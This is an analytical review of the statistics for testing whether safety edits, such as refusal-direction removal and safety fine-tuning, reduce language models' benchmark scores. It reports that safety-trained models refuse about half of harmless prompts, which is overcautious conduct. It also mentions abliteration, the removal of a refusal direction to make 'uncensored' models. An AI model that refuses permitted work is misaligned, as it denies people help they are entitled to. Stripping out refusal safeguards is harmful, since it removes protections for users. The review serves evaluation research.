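A safety edit can lower a benchmark score because it removes something the model needed for the test, or because any change of that size would disturb the model. To help tell these apart, researchers can use a control edit of the same kind and size but with no safety content, usually made with a random direction in place of the meaningful one. *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models* (2026), a study of how models decline to answer, used such a control to check that its effects came from one particular direction rather than from any change of similar size.

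In *Can LLMs Reliably Self-Report Adversarial Prefills, and How?*, Nguyen, Ahmed and Kim (2026) ran this control on six open models with 8 to 32 billion parameters. They removed the refusal direction from one copy of each model and a random direction from another, then tested both copies and the original on a sample of 1,000 MMLU questions. The changes below are calculated from the models' accuracies.

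| Model | Unedited accuracy (%) | Change after refusal edit (points) | Change after random edit (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 65.7 | +0.5 | +0.2 |
| Qwen3-8B | 69.4 | +0.7 | +0.3 |
| Qwen3-14B | 64.8 | +0.4 | −0.6 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 71.2 | +0.1 | +0.2 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 76.4 | −0.2 | +0.5 |
| Qwen3-32B | 74.7 | −2.1 | +0.1 |

Nguyen and colleagues conclude that both edits left general capability intact, since accuracy changed by at most "2.1% of base". That figure is in percentage points, and is equivalent to a 2.8% fall relative to Qwen3-32B's original score.

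### The noise band

With 1,000 questions, each question is worth 0.1 points. The random edits changed scores by between −6 and +5 questions, which shows roughly how much a score can change after an edit with no particular target. Four of the six refusal edits stayed within that range, and Qwen3-8B gained seven questions, only two above it. Qwen3-32B lost 21 questions, more than three times the largest change after any random edit.

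Four of the six models scored higher without their refusal direction, but five scored higher after losing a random direction, so the gains don't show that refusal training had been holding the models back slightly. Averaging over the models would hide the one large change, because the average change is −0.1 points for the refusal edits and +0.1 for the random ones.

If the six control changes came from the same normal distribution, a seventh would fall between about −0.9 and +1.2 points 95% of the time. The change for Qwen3-32B is well outside that range too.

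### What six controls leave open

Six controls prove much less without the assumption of a normal distribution. If seven changes come from the same distribution, in any order, the last is as likely as any other to be the highest or the lowest, so it falls outside the range of the first six with probability 2/7, or 29%. Ranking alone therefore can't give a p-value below 1/7 for a fall, however large it is. *SteerCheck* (Luo, Liang and Xuan, 2026) ran into the same limit on a larger scale. Its first screen used 100 random directions, and the smallest p-value it could produce after correction was about 0.03, too high for the paper's 1% threshold. The final test used 320 random directions.

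The six controls also come from six different models. Qwen3-32B has only one control figure, so the other five can't show whether that model is unusually sensitive to editing. Testing several random directions on each model would show this. *What Does Activation Steering Control?* (2026) used five for each comparison, matched in length to the real direction, and reported a main effect averaging 4.94 standardised units, with a standard deviation of 0.10 across the five. Nguyen and colleagues used ten random directions per model in their main experiment, but their MMLU table has one control figure per model and no spread. If those figures are averages over ten edits, the band is narrower than it would be for single edits.

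A random direction is also a lenient control. In a space of thousands of dimensions, it is almost perpendicular to any particular direction the model relies on, so removing it may disturb the model less than removing a direction the model uses heavily. Luo and colleagues therefore match edits by how much they change the model's predictions on neutral text, instead of by length. Even with this matching, a direction meant to make Qwen3-14B less sycophantic (less inclined to agree with the user) had a larger average effect than all 320 random ones. The team then built 320 more directions from the same training examples, with the labels randomly swapped. Four of those had a larger effect than the real direction, so its effect was not significant at the 1% level. This stricter control also has a weakness, because a quarter of the swapped-label directions still pointed largely the same way as the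 original (cosine similarity of at least 0.5).

A random edit still changes a model's output. In *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026), removing a random direction changed the wording of 42 of 50 responses in one half of the experiment and 44 of 50 in the other. The behaviour under study changed on only four items in the first half and none in the second.

The random edits make it unlikely that Qwen3-32B lost 21 questions merely because someone edited its weights, but they don't show that refusal and knowledge share mechanisms. A better test of that would be to remove another meaningful direction that affects the model's predictions equally strongly but is unrelated to refusal.

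The scoring is another possible explanation. The models could write only four tokens (words or pieces of words), and the researchers took the first A, B, C or D in the response as the answer. A model that began with an explanation instead of a letter could score lower even if it knew as much as before. Publishing the number of unreadable answers for each version would show whether this happened.

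Controls are most useful when scores fall. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025) removed the refusal direction from four reasoning models and found generally lower scores on competition mathematics, graduate-level science and hard reasoning puzzles. The paper suggests that refusal and general ability are partly entangled. But it compared only the original and refusal-edited models, so the damage could have come from editing in general.

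### McNemar's test

McNemar's test can check whether Qwen3-32B's MMLU drop exceeds noise within that one model, without any controls. *When LLMs get significantly worse* (Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues, 2026) recommends the test for checking whether a compressed model has lost accuracy, which is a problem with the same structure.

The test uses only the discordant items, which are the b losses (only the original is right) and the c gains (only the edited version is right).

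If the edit has no effect on accuracy, each discordant item is equally likely to be a loss or a gain. The number of losses then behaves like the number of heads in b + c tosses of a fair coin, which has a standard deviation of √(b + c)/2. One extra loss also means one gain fewer, so the difference b − c varies twice as much, with a standard deviation of √(b + c). Dividing the difference by its standard deviation and squaring gives McNemar's statistic:

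(b − c)² / (b + c)

A value above 3.84, the square of 1.96, is significant at the 5% level.

*Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (Kotawala, 2026) gives the counts for a borderline case. Of 10,042 items from the common-sense test HellaSwag, 295 were answered correctly only by Gemma-7B and 249 only by Llama-3-8B. McNemar's statistic is 46²/544 = 3.89, which gives p = 0.049. An exact calculation from the coin-toss probabilities gives p = 0.054, just above the 0.05 threshold. *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data* (Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake, 2013) compares several versions of the test and finds the exact one too conservative. It favours the mid-p version, which counts only half the probability of the observed result and also gives p = 0.049 for HellaSwag. A result this close to the threshold is weak evidence under any of these versions.

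Kübler and colleagues use a one-sided test, which detects only losses and halves the p-value when accuracy has fallen. This suits an engineer checking only whether compression reduced accuracy, but a researcher who would also have reported a gain needs the two-sided test.

### Twenty-one lost questions, with and without the counts

For Qwen3-32B, the published accuracies give b − c = 21 but not b + c. The edited model might have lost 31 correct answers and gained 10, or lost 71 and gained 50, since accuracy falls by 2.1 points in both cases. The table below gives the results calculated for each case.

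| Discordant items | Losses / gains | Standard error (points) | McNemar's statistic | Two-sided p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 41 (about 4%) | 31 / 10 | 0.6 | 10.8 | 0.001 |
| 121 (about 12%) | 71 / 50 | 1.1 | 3.6 | 0.056 |

The net loss of 21 answers is very unlikely to be chance if the edit changed 4% of answers, but it isn't significant if the edit changed 12%, because a loss of that size arises more easily by luck when more answers change in both directions. The loss is significant at the 5% level if no more than 113 answers changed. But Qwen3-32B stands out only because it had the largest change of six models. A Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests, lowers the limit to 63 answers.

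Both shares are realistic. Kübler and colleagues measured how often answers switched between right and wrong across a suite of benchmarks, mostly with models set to give their most likely answer. Running Llama-3.1-8B again changed 1.3% of results because of rounding errors in the computation. Switching hardware or software in ways that should make no difference changed 2.4 to 2.8%. Most of the quantized models, which store or process numbers less precisely to save computing power, differed from the originals on about 3 to 13% of results.

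The random edits give a rough estimate of how many MMLU answers an edit changes. If an edit has no effect on average, the expected square of the net change, b − c, equals the number of changed answers, b + c. The six control changes, in questions, are +2, +3, −6, +2, +5 and +1. Their average square is about 13, which suggests that a typical random edit changed about 13 answers in 1,000, or 1.3%. The same calculation for the five other refusal edits gives 19. These estimates are very imprecise. Assuming the same underlying rate in all six models, the 95% interval for the controls runs from about 5 to 64 changed answers. Still, the estimates make a 4% rate of changed answers more plausible than 12%, so Qwen3-32B's fall is probably more than sampling noise.

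For the other five models, the small changes are consistent with no effect or a small loss. On 1,000 questions, the minimum detectable effect is about 1 point if 1.3% of answers change and about 1.8 points if 4% change.

Real comparisons can differ even more in how many answers change. Kotawala lists two pairs of models with nearly equal gaps on the 12,032 questions of MMLU-Pro, 0.10 and 0.08 points. The models in one pair are closely related and disagreed on 52 questions, while those in the other disagreed on 2,888. These counts give standard errors of 0.06 and 0.45 points, a sevenfold difference that readers couldn't infer from the averages.

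The total number of changed answers doesn't show whether accuracy changed either. Kübler and colleagues tested two compressed versions of Llama-3.1-8B that differed from the original on 9.0% and 8.7% of questions. Accuracy fell by 0.79 points in one, which was highly significant on about 25,000 questions, and rose by 0.04 points in the other. A paper therefore needs to report separately how many answers became wrong and how many became right, or better, publish every model's result on every question. Kotawala's reporting checklist includes these per-question results so that others can check a claim.

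McNemar's test shows whether a drop in score is larger than chance would explain, but it doesn't identify the cause. Kübler and colleagues saw one compressed version of Llama-3.3-70B fall from 57% to 18%, with a p-value of practically zero. They traced this to an apparent bug in the software running the model, and found a much smaller drop in a spot check with different software.

### An error of a factor of two in planning

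The number of discordant items also determines how many questions a new test needs. Many researchers use a sample-size calculator for independent groups and then adjust the result for pairing. Kotawala shows how this can mistakenly give half the number of questions required.

In Kotawala's example, two models have true accuracies of 65% and 60%, and their results on individual questions have a correlation ρ of 0.3. Detecting the difference with 80% power takes 1,028 questions. The faulty shortcut multiplies 736 by 1 − ρ, or 0.7, which gives only 515.

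The missing factor comes from the variance. If each model's result on a question has variance σ², the paired difference has variance

2σ²(1 − ρ)

The starting figure of 736 includes only one σ², so it is the right sample size for comparing one group with a fixed, known value. Multiplying it by 1 − ρ adjusts for pairing but leaves out the second model's noise. With 515 questions, the calculated chance of detecting the difference is about 51%, instead of the planned 80%.

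Kotawala attributes the figure of 736 to several common tools, including the two-sample function in pwr, a package for the statistics language R. The package's own guide, Ford's *Getting started with the pwr package*, contradicts this. It uses that function to compare 55% with 50% and gets 1,565 people per group, twice what the formula in Kotawala's table would give. An example in *Proportion tests*, from the University of Virginia's StatLab, follows the same convention. For 65% against 60%, the function should therefore return about 1,471 per group, and multiplying by 0.7 gives 1,030, which is almost exactly right. The error is real, but it comes from adjusting a one-sample figure, which pwr calculates with a different function.

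For a safety edit, it is simpler to plan the sample size from the expected share of discordant items, the questions that only one of the two models answers correctly. Detecting a 2-point loss with 80% power takes about 780 questions if 4% are discordant and about 2,350 if 12% are. A small pilot with the edited model would give a first estimate of that share.

### A refusal edit that changed decisions

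MMLU measures knowledge, so it can miss changes in how a model makes decisions. *Abliteration Is Not a Scalpel* (Fafuła, 2026) looked for such changes with many more repeated measurements. Abliteration means deleting the refusal direction from a model's weights, and it is the usual way to make "uncensored" versions of open models. The paper compared Gemma-4-26B and Qwen3-30B with their abliterated versions, both from the same publisher.

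Each model predicted whether 60 stocks on the Warsaw exchange would rise or fall over the coming week. It made each prediction five times a week for 18 weeks, for a total of 5,400 decisions per model and 21,600 overall. Every model received the same prompt and analysts' briefs. Weekly stock movements are close to a coin flip, so a consistent difference between two versions reflects inclination more than skill. The original models never refused the task, so the edit had no refusals to remove.

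| Outcome | Gemma: change (95% interval) | Qwen: change (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Share of predictions that a stock would rise (points) | +12.2 (8.5 to 16.0) | +7.4 (5.0 to 9.7) |
| Average stated confidence (scale 0 to 1) | −0.008 (−0.010 to −0.006) | +0.109 (0.097 to 0.120) |
| Length of the model's self-criticism (words) | +4.0 (3.8 to 4.2) | +7.4 (7.1 to 7.7) |
| Words of uncertainty per 100 words of self-criticism | −0.95 (−1.11 to −0.80) | −2.17 (−2.25 to −2.09) |

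Predictions from the same week depend on the same market news, so Fafuła treats the week as the independent unit and calculates the intervals by resampling the 18 weeks. Gemma's interval for optimism implies a standard error of about 1.9 points, whereas treating all the decisions as independent would give at most 1.0. Eighteen weeks is a small number to resample, but the result doesn't depend on the resampling. In each family, the abliterated model was more optimistic in 16 of the 18 weeks. If each model were equally likely to be the more optimistic one in any week, as in the coin-toss reasoning of McNemar's test, a split at least that uneven would have a probability of about 0.001.

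Fafuła registered three hypotheses before the main data came in. Only the first, a rise in optimism, was confirmed as planned. The second was that fewer decisions would have a stated confidence of 0.45 or less, but almost none had confidence that low in any version. The third concerned words of uncertainty, but Fafuła fixed the word list only after the run, so that result counts as exploratory.

The reversal in confidence is also exploratory. Qwen's confidence rose by about a tenth of the scale, while Gemma's average fell by less than a hundredth, though its interval excludes zero. Gemma's distribution changed more than its average. The share of its decisions at a confidence of 0.60 or below rose from 16% to 30%, but Fafuła chose that cut-off after seeing the data. It is safer to conclude that the edit made Qwen clearly more confident and did not do the same to Gemma.

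Fafuła attributes the reversal to differences between the base models, since the publisher's method was the same. But there is only one abliterated version per family, and the publisher hasn't fully disclosed its procedure. Repeating the edit on the same model would show how much of the difference comes from the particular edit. The study also has no random edit for comparison, so it shows that abliterated models decide differently but not that the refusal direction is responsible.

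Fafuła caught two other sources of false effects. An early pilot compared models compressed with different software. Its main finding, that abliteration removed low-confidence decisions, did not replicate with uncompressed models. Later, Fafuła found that the abliterated Gemma came with an outdated template that garbled its instructions, so he discarded that run and repeated all 5,400 decisions.

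In *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026) added directions for behaviours such as concision or initiative to three models. They generated 20 responses to each of up to 96 prompts and had another model score each response from 1 to 4 for 67 behaviours. Between 33% and 50% of the tested pairs showed a significant side effect after correction for multiple tests. The median significant change was 0.20 to 0.25 points, about twice the smallest effect the team says the design could detect. Random directions moved scores by only about 0.007 points, so adding just any direction doesn't explain the side effects.

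## Reasoning scores after safety training: the dispute over a "safety tax"

Safety training can alter every weight in a model, a broader change than deleting one direction. The potential loss of capability may be largest in reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before answering. *SafeChain* (Jiang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) reported that safety training preserved the mathematics and programming scores of two such models and might even raise some. A month later, *Safety Tax* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) reported lower scores after training other models on a sample of the same data. It called the loss a "safety tax" and noted that the result contradicted the earlier one. Several later papers assume the tax exists and propose ways to avoid it.

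### SafeChain's own scores

To build the SafeChain dataset, Jiang and colleagues took 50,000 prompts, half of them harmful, and had a large reasoning model answer each one five times. They kept a prompt only if a safety classifier passed all five answers, which left 40,000 prompts, each with one answer and its reasoning. They then trained R1-7B and R1-8B, two small open models that had learned to reason from DeepSeek-R1's outputs, on this dataset. On StrongReject, a set of harmful requests, the share of safe responses rose from 36.4% to 53.4% for R1-7B and from 46.6% to 62.3% for R1-8B.

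The next table shows four of the six capability scores as numbers of correct answers. GSM8K is a set of school mathematics problems, and AIME 2024 is the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a contest for strong school students.

| Test | Items | R1-7B: before → after | R1-8B: before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 1,319 | 1,068 → 1,049 | 977 → 977 |
| MATH500 | 500 | 417 → 418 | 433 → 416 |
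| AIME 2024 | 30 | 12 → 10 | 5 → 13 |
| HumanEval | 164 | 64 → 104 | 74 → 90 |

The paper's example of a possible gain is MATH500, where R1-7B answered one more question correctly, but R1-8B answered 17 fewer on the same benchmark. By Wang's rule of thumb for paired single runs, that loss is about 2.1 standard errors from zero, so "preserved" is too favorable a description.

R1-8B's net gain of eight AIME problems, or 26.7 points, is large, but it could not be statistically significant after a Bonferroni correction for the 12 before-and-after comparisons in the paper's table. That correction requires a p-value below 0.004. The coin-toss reasoning behind McNemar's test gives the possible p-values without any item-level data. They range from 0.008, if the model gained eight problems and lost none, to 0.10, if it lost all five it had solved before and gained 13 others.

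R1-7B's gain of 40 HumanEval problems is far too large to be chance, but it probably isn't new programming ability. Jiang and colleagues also trained the model on the same prompts with short answers from GPT-3.5, an older model that doesn't reason at length, and HumanEval rose almost as much, to 102 problems. The original R1-7B score of 39% is unusually low, since Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026) measured 90% for the same model in *SAVeR²*. Jiang and colleagues set the models to always choose the likeliest next word, and added a repetition penalty on programming tests because the models tended to repeat themselves. Either setting could have made the original model's answers worse, in which case almost any further training might have helped.

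### The tax, counted in questions

Huang and colleagues worked mainly with s1.1-32B, a larger reasoning model. They trained one copy on 1,000 examples from SafeChain and another on their own 1,000-example dataset, DirectRefusal, in which the reasoning before every refusal is "I should not answer this question!" The share of harmful answers fell from 60.4% to 30.8% with SafeChain and to 0.8% with DirectRefusal.

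All the reasoning scores correspond to whole numbers of questions, which is consistent with a single run per model. The p-values below come from applying the exact version of McNemar's test to those numbers. Each range covers every pattern of changed answers that could produce the published scores.

| Test | Items | Original | After SafeChain | Possible p-values | After DirectRefusal | Possible p-values |
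|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 30 | 12 | 9 | 0.25 to 0.66 | 4 | 0.008 to 0.08 |
| GPQA-Diamond | 198 | 116 | 102 | below 0.001 to 0.33 | 70 | at most 0.001 |
| MATH500 | 500 | 458 | 437 | below 0.001 to 0.05 | 244 | below 0.001 |

The DirectRefusal losses on GPQA and MATH500 are clear no matter which answers changed. SafeChain's loss of three AIME problems can't be significant, because even three losses and no gains would happen by chance a quarter of the time. Its GPQA loss is borderline, at about two standard errors by the rule of thumb. Its MATH500 loss is clearer, at about three standard errors. The p-value for that loss would rise to 0.05 only if the trained model had solved all 42 problems that the original missed, which is hard to believe.

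Huang and colleagues summarise the SafeChain result as an average fall of 7.09 points over the three tests. The average gives each test equal weight, so one AIME problem counts as much as nearly 17 MATH500 problems. By the rule of thumb, the 30 AIME problems account for 84% of the variance in the average, and the fall is about 2.3 standard errors. If every question is weighted equally, the fall is smaller, at 5.2 points (38 of 728 questions), but much more certain, at about 3.8 standard errors.

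Two more reasoning models also scored lower on GPQA after safety training. DeepSeek-32B fell by 1.01 points after training on SafeChain, from 110 correct answers to 108. LIMO-32B fell from 98 correct answers to 82, and its rate of harmful answers did not improve, going from 29.5% to 30.5%. The average loss across the three models is 5.4 points, about 2.6 standard errors if the models' changes are independent. They may not be, since all three models answered the same 198 questions.

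The two papers report similar drops but describe them differently. On AIME, R1-7B went from 12 to 10 and s1.1-32B from 12 to 9, yet the first result appears under "preserves" and the second under "degradation". On MATH500, R1-8B lost 3.4 points and s1.1-32B lost 4.2. The training also differed. More than half of the original SafeChain examples are answers to harmless prompts, while Huang and colleagues used only plain harmful requests and went through them five times. Training only on harmful requests may well lower reasoning scores more than training that also includes ordinary answers.

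### What repeated runs can settle

Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025), in *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, measured how much such scores vary without further training. They ran nine reasoning models 20 times each on AIME 2024, MATH500 and the 40 problems of AMC 2023, another school contest. Between runs, they changed only the random seed, the number that determines which words the model samples. They report standard deviations of 5 to 15 points, with the most variation on the two small tests, AIME and AMC.

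The upper figure is too high for a standard deviation, which can't exceed 9.1 points if a model answers 30 questions independently, so 15 may be the distance between a model's best and worst runs. In their main results, from ten runs per model, the standard deviations on AIME 2024 are about 3 to 9 points for models that score above 20%. R1-7B, one of the two models in the SafeChain paper, averages 52.3% with a standard deviation of 6.3 points. The difference between two single runs of that model would have a standard deviation of 8.9 points, or 2.7 problems, so a fall of two or three problems is ordinary for a model that samples its answers.

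Hochlehnert and colleagues found that averages of one or two runs were very unstable and that ten runs reduced the variation sharply, so they recommend at least ten for small tests. Ten runs were enough to distinguish a gain that could easily be noise from one that probably was not, in two models trained further from a 1.5-billion-parameter version of R1. Open-RS2 scored 31.3% on AIME 2024 against 28.7% for the original, a difference of 0.9 standard errors calculated from the run-to-run variation. DeepScaleR scored 37.0%, a difference of 3.2 standard errors, and also gained 8.0 points on AIME 2025.

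The gain on new problems matters because more runs on the same 30 problems only make the estimate for those problems more precise. The next table shows when more runs stop helping. It uses R1-7B's standard deviation of 6.3 points for both the original and the edited model. The last column adds noise from the choice of problems, under the invented assumption that the edit's effect on the chance of success varies across problems with a standard deviation of 15 points.

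| Runs per model | Minimum detectable effect on these 30 problems (points) | Minimum detectable effect for similar problems in general (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24.9 | 26.1 |
| 4 | 12.5 | 14.6 |
| 10 | 7.9 | 11.0 |
| 64 | 3.1 | 8.3 |
| Unlimited | 0 | 7.7 |

Increasing the number of runs from one to ten cuts the smallest detectable effect in the last column by more than half. Going from ten to 64 lowers it by less than 3 points, and further runs barely change it. Adding the 2025 problems would lower it more than running the 2024 problems hundreds of times.

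Averaging also can't remove differences in how two models were tested. Hochlehnert and colleagues ran the same models on five computer clusters and got AIME averages that differed by up to 6 points for R1-7B and 8 points for another model. Switching between two standard evaluation programs changed one model's score from 22.2% to 17.7%. On MATH500, R1-7B averaged 94.1% in their tests and 83.4% in the SafeChain paper, a gap of more than 50 questions. An original model and its edited copy therefore need to be tested with the same hardware, software, prompt and length limit, which means running the baseline again instead of copying its score from another paper.

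### Reinforcement learning, measured 64 times

*Beyond SFT* (Jia, Baracaldo and Liu, 2025) provides the most precise measurements in this dispute. It compares supervised training, in which a model learns to copy example answers, with reinforcement learning, in which the model writes its own answers and a second model scores them for safety. The paper concludes that reinforcement learning makes models safer while keeping or slightly improving their reasoning.

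The reported percentages are consistent with 64 runs per model on AIME, eight on GPQA-Diamond and four on MATH500. For example, R1-7B's 46.30% on AIME 2024 is 889 correct answers out of 1,920. The table shows changes from the original model in percentage points. STAR-1 is a set of about 1,000 carefully filtered safety examples, and the reinforcement learning used the same prompts.

| Model and test | SafeChain, supervised | STAR-1, supervised | Reinforcement learning |
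|---|---|---|---|
| R1-7B, GPQA-Diamond | −0.76 | −1.70 | +0.44 |
| R1-7B, MATH500 | −0.95 | −0.20 | +0.30 |
| R1-7B, AIME 2024 | −3.70 | +0.58 | +3.23 |
| R1-7B, AIME 2025 | −1.88 | +1.35 | +1.62 |
| Qwen3-8B, GPQA-Diamond | −2.52 | +0.26 | −1.20 |
| Qwen3-8B, MATH500 | −1.40 | −0.90 | 0.00 |
| Qwen3-8B, AIME 2024 | −6.62 | +0.47 | +0.94 |
| Qwen3-8B, AIME 2025 | −1.51 | +1.98 | +3.54 |

The first column is relevant to the original disagreement because R1-7B is one of the models Jiang and colleagues trained. All eight changes are losses. If losses and gains were equally likely and independent, eight losses out of eight would have a p-value of 0.008. The changes aren't independent, since they come from only two trained models, but the pattern favours a small loss over no loss. R1-7B lost 1 to 4 points, so Jia and colleagues exaggerate when they write that models trained on SafeChain or another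 such dataset scored "far below" the original. SafeChain also didn't improve safety on either of their tests.

The paper singles out a gain of 3.23 points on AIME 2024 after reinforcement learning. With 64 runs and R1-7B's run-to-run variation, the standard error on these 30 problems is about 1.1 points, so the gain is 2.9 standard errors and unlikely to be sampling luck. It is less clear whether the gain extends to similar problems, because it would be statistically significant for such problems only if the effect of training varied little between them, with a standard deviation below about 7 points. Three other AIME comparisons also show gains, which adds some support, but two of them share problems or a model with this one.

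Reinforcement learning is also hard to tell apart from supervised training on good data. Averaged over the eight rows, it scored only 0.9 points higher than supervised training on STAR-1. Jia and colleagues cite STAR-1's 1.70-point loss on GPQA as an example of the harm supervised training does. But with eight runs of 198 questions, the standard error from sampling alone is probably between 1.0 and 1.5 points, so that loss is within noise, as is their own method's 1.20-point loss with Qwen3-8B.

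Jia and colleagues also offer an explanation for the harm. They measured entropy, which is high when the model is unsure what to write next, at words such as "wait" and "but", where a model might change course. On AIME 2024 problems, it averaged 3.12 in the original R1-7B, 3.00 after reinforcement learning and 2.73 after supervised training on STAR-1. They link the lowest figure to degraded reasoning. But the STAR-1 model scored 0.58 points higher than the original on the same problems, so there was no drop in score for lower entropy to explain.

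### Training data in the model's own words

Xie, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models*, suspected that the tax comes from training a model on text unlike its own. They had the model rewrite each safety example in its own words, kept the original wording wherever the rewrite rambled or commented on the task, and trained the model on the result. Their main tests used s1.1-7B, with 198 questions from GPQA-Diamond, 500 from MATH500, 1,319 from GSM8K and 12,032 from MMLU-Pro. They report one score per test and no measure of variation between runs.

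Ordinary training on DirectRefusal lowered the average score on the four tests from 57.8% to 18.5%, while training on rewritten examples lowered it only to 48.7%. That 30.2-point difference is far beyond noise. On MATH500 alone, the model solved 328 problems after training on rewritten examples, compared with 51 after ordinary training. The remaining safety tax is also real, since the original model solved 407.

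A second improvement, a 3.4-point rise in the average score with STAR-1, is harder to interpret because it combines gains on smaller tests with a clear loss on the largest. MATH500 rose by 10.1 points and GSM8K by 3.4, while GPQA rose by seven questions, which is within noise. MMLU-Pro fell by 3.4 points, which is about ten standard errors on its 12,032 questions.

The best result came from QLoRA, which uses fewer resources by training a small set of added weights and leaving the originals unchanged. With rewritten DirectRefusal examples, the average safety score rose from 38.3% to 98.7%, and the average reasoning score went from 57.8% to 59.2%. No single reasoning test shows a clear gain or loss, so this result suggests that a large safety gain need not reduce reasoning much, at least in one training run on one model.

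Xie and colleagues also found that models scored higher when their solutions more closely resembled the original model's, and concluded that the shift in style causes the loss. The correlation can't establish that, because a model that stops reasoning will write text unlike the original's and also get more problems wrong. The experiment with rewritten data is better evidence because the researchers changed the examples themselves.

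### Projected gradients and one-question gains

Sun and colleagues go further and describe their method, SAVeR², as "effectively eliminating the safety tax". It trains a model by reinforcement learning on safety prompts and reasoning problems together. Each kind of data gives a gradient, the direction in which to change the weights. If the safety gradient g_s points partly against the reasoning gradient g_r, the method subtracts the opposing part:

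g̃_s = g_s − [ min(0, g_s · g_r) / ‖g_r‖² ] g_r

When the two gradients don't conflict, the minimum is zero and the safety gradient is unchanged. When they do, the corrected gradient is perpendicular to g_r, so a very small step along it leaves reasoning performance unchanged. Real training steps are larger, and the paper's proof only limits the remaining loss. The guarantee also applies only to the reasoning problems in the training data, not to those in the benchmark.

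Each score on the small tests corresponds to a whole number of questions, which is again consistent with a single run. LiveCodeBench, a set of competitive programming problems, has 166 items here.

| Test | Items | 1.5B model | 7B model | 14B model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 30 | 9 → 10 | 17 → 17 | 20 → 21 |
| LiveCodeBench | 166 | 22 → 23 | 66 → 56 | 83 → 85 |
| HumanEval | 164 | 107 → 118 | 147 → 148 | 145 → 148 |

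Each AIME gain of 3.33 points is one problem. The largest changes are the 7B model's loss of 10 LiveCodeBench problems and the 1.5B model's gain of 11 HumanEval problems, and neither is significant by the rule of thumb (p ≈ 0.11 and 0.07). Without the projection, the 7B model solved 54 LiveCodeBench problems instead of 56, so this test provides no evidence that the projection prevents a loss.

MMLU scores, however, fell for three of four models. The 1.5B model lost 1.39 points, the 14B model lost 3.10 and the 671B model lost 1.34, while the 7B model gained 1.79. If Sun and colleagues used the full test of about 14,000 questions, all four changes exceed sampling noise. The method may keep the tax small, but the results on the paper's largest test contradict the claim that it eliminates the tax.

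Any gains would also be hard to attribute to safety training, because the same training included mathematics, programming and general problems. Training another copy on the reasoning problems alone would show how much the safety part raises or lowers the scores.

### Drops that are not lost ability

After safety training, a model may still be able to solve a problem but get no credit because it reasons too briefly, refuses, writes nonsense, or gives its answer in a form the grading program can't parse.

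Shortened reasoning probably caused much of the DirectRefusal loss, since every training example shows the model thinking for only one sentence. The scores of Qwen-32B-instruct, the model from which s1.1-32B was made, support this. Before any reasoning training, it solved 5 AIME problems and 80 GPQA questions. After DirectRefusal, s1.1-32B solved 4 and 70, and DeepSeek-32B solved 80 on GPQA. On both tests, the models fell back roughly to where they had been before they learned to reason at length. On MATH500, however, s1.1-32B dropped to 244 problems, well below Qwen-32B-instruct's 326, so something else must have contributed to that loss.

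A researcher can check whether reduced reasoning explains a lower score by comparing the length of the reasoning before and after training, and then controlling it. Jiang and colleagues used two suitable techniques to study safety. ZeroThink makes the model start with an empty chain of thought. MoreThink removes the marker that ends the reasoning and can insert "Wait", so that the model keeps reasoning. If MoreThink restores the trained model's score, the model still has the ability and has only stopped using it. If the original model under ZeroThink scores about as low as the trained one, missing reasoning is enough to explain the drop. The lower score is still the relevant one for users who can't control the reasoning.

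Models often refuse harmless questions after safety training. Xie and colleagues tested s1.1-7B on XSTest, which includes harmless prompts that look dangerous. The original model refused none of the harmless prompts, but after training on DirectRefusal or STAR-1 it refused about half. An early version of SAVeR² refused 42% of them, compared with 3% for its original model. Sun and colleagues reduced this to 10% by adding harmless prompts to the training. Safety-trained models could also refuse some science questions in a capability test, such as those about toxins or viruses, and these refusals would be scored as wrong answers.

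Refusals in benchmark answers are easy to count, especially when they repeat a fixed sentence. Researchers can then report accuracy on all questions and on only those that the model tried to answer both before and after safety training. The second figure can be skewed, because the refused questions could be harder or easier than the others.

A third possibility is that the output is incoherent. Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) found this in *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, which studies the reverse problem, how ordinary training affects safety. They trained small models on tests with one-letter or yes-or-no answers. Some of the models then gave one-character replies to harmful requests as well, and an automated judge marked many of these meaningless replies as unsafe. A loss of capability was therefore recorded as a loss of safety. Automated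 scoring can just as easily record a change in how a model answers as a loss of capability.

Vishnubhotla and colleagues checked coherence with perplexity, a measure of how improbable a text is under another language model. High perplexity flagged the broken replies, but it wouldn't flag a polite refusal, which is fluent, so refusals still need to be counted separately. Reading a few dozen answers by hand would catch both problems.

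Unreadable or unfinished answers seem to have affected some of the scores Xie and colleagues reported. They allowed 5,000 tokens for the reasoning and the answer together, while Hochlehnert and colleagues allowed most models about 32,000 and found that tighter limits lowered accuracy. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which Xie and colleagues included for reference, scored 19.2% on MATH500 in their tests but 77.1% in those by Hochlehnert and colleagues. This model doesn't write long chains of thought, so it probably didn't run out of tokens. It's more likely that the scoring software failed to extract its answers.

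The MMLU-Pro result is stronger evidence of unreadable answers. Its questions have up to ten options, so guessing would score at least 10%. After ordinary training on a safety dataset called R1-ACT, s1.1-7B scored 4.3%. Even if its readable answers were only as accurate as guesses, at least 57% of its responses must have contained no answer that the scoring program could use. The score is therefore a poor measure of what the model knows.

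Researchers can easily check their scores by publishing how many answers hit the length limit and how many had no extracted answer, marking a sample by hand, and confirming that a well-known model gets its usual score. These checks would also help with the largest discrepancy in this literature. Huang et al. and Xie et al., which share an author, both trained s1.1-32B on DirectRefusal with the same learning rate and number of passes. The original model solved 458 MATH500 problems in one paper and 463 in the other. The two trained models scored the same on GPQA, but one solved 244 MATH500 problems and the other solved 372. Marking both sets of answers with the same program would show how much of that gap comes from the marking and how much from the training runs.

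## Unlearning: when the training run is the source of noise

Developers use unlearning to remove private data or methods for making weapons from a model while keeping everything else. The surest way would be to retrain the model without the unwanted data, but that costs too much for a large model, so they adjust the finished model instead. They then check that scores on the removed knowledge have fallen and that scores on everything else, often called utility, have not changed.

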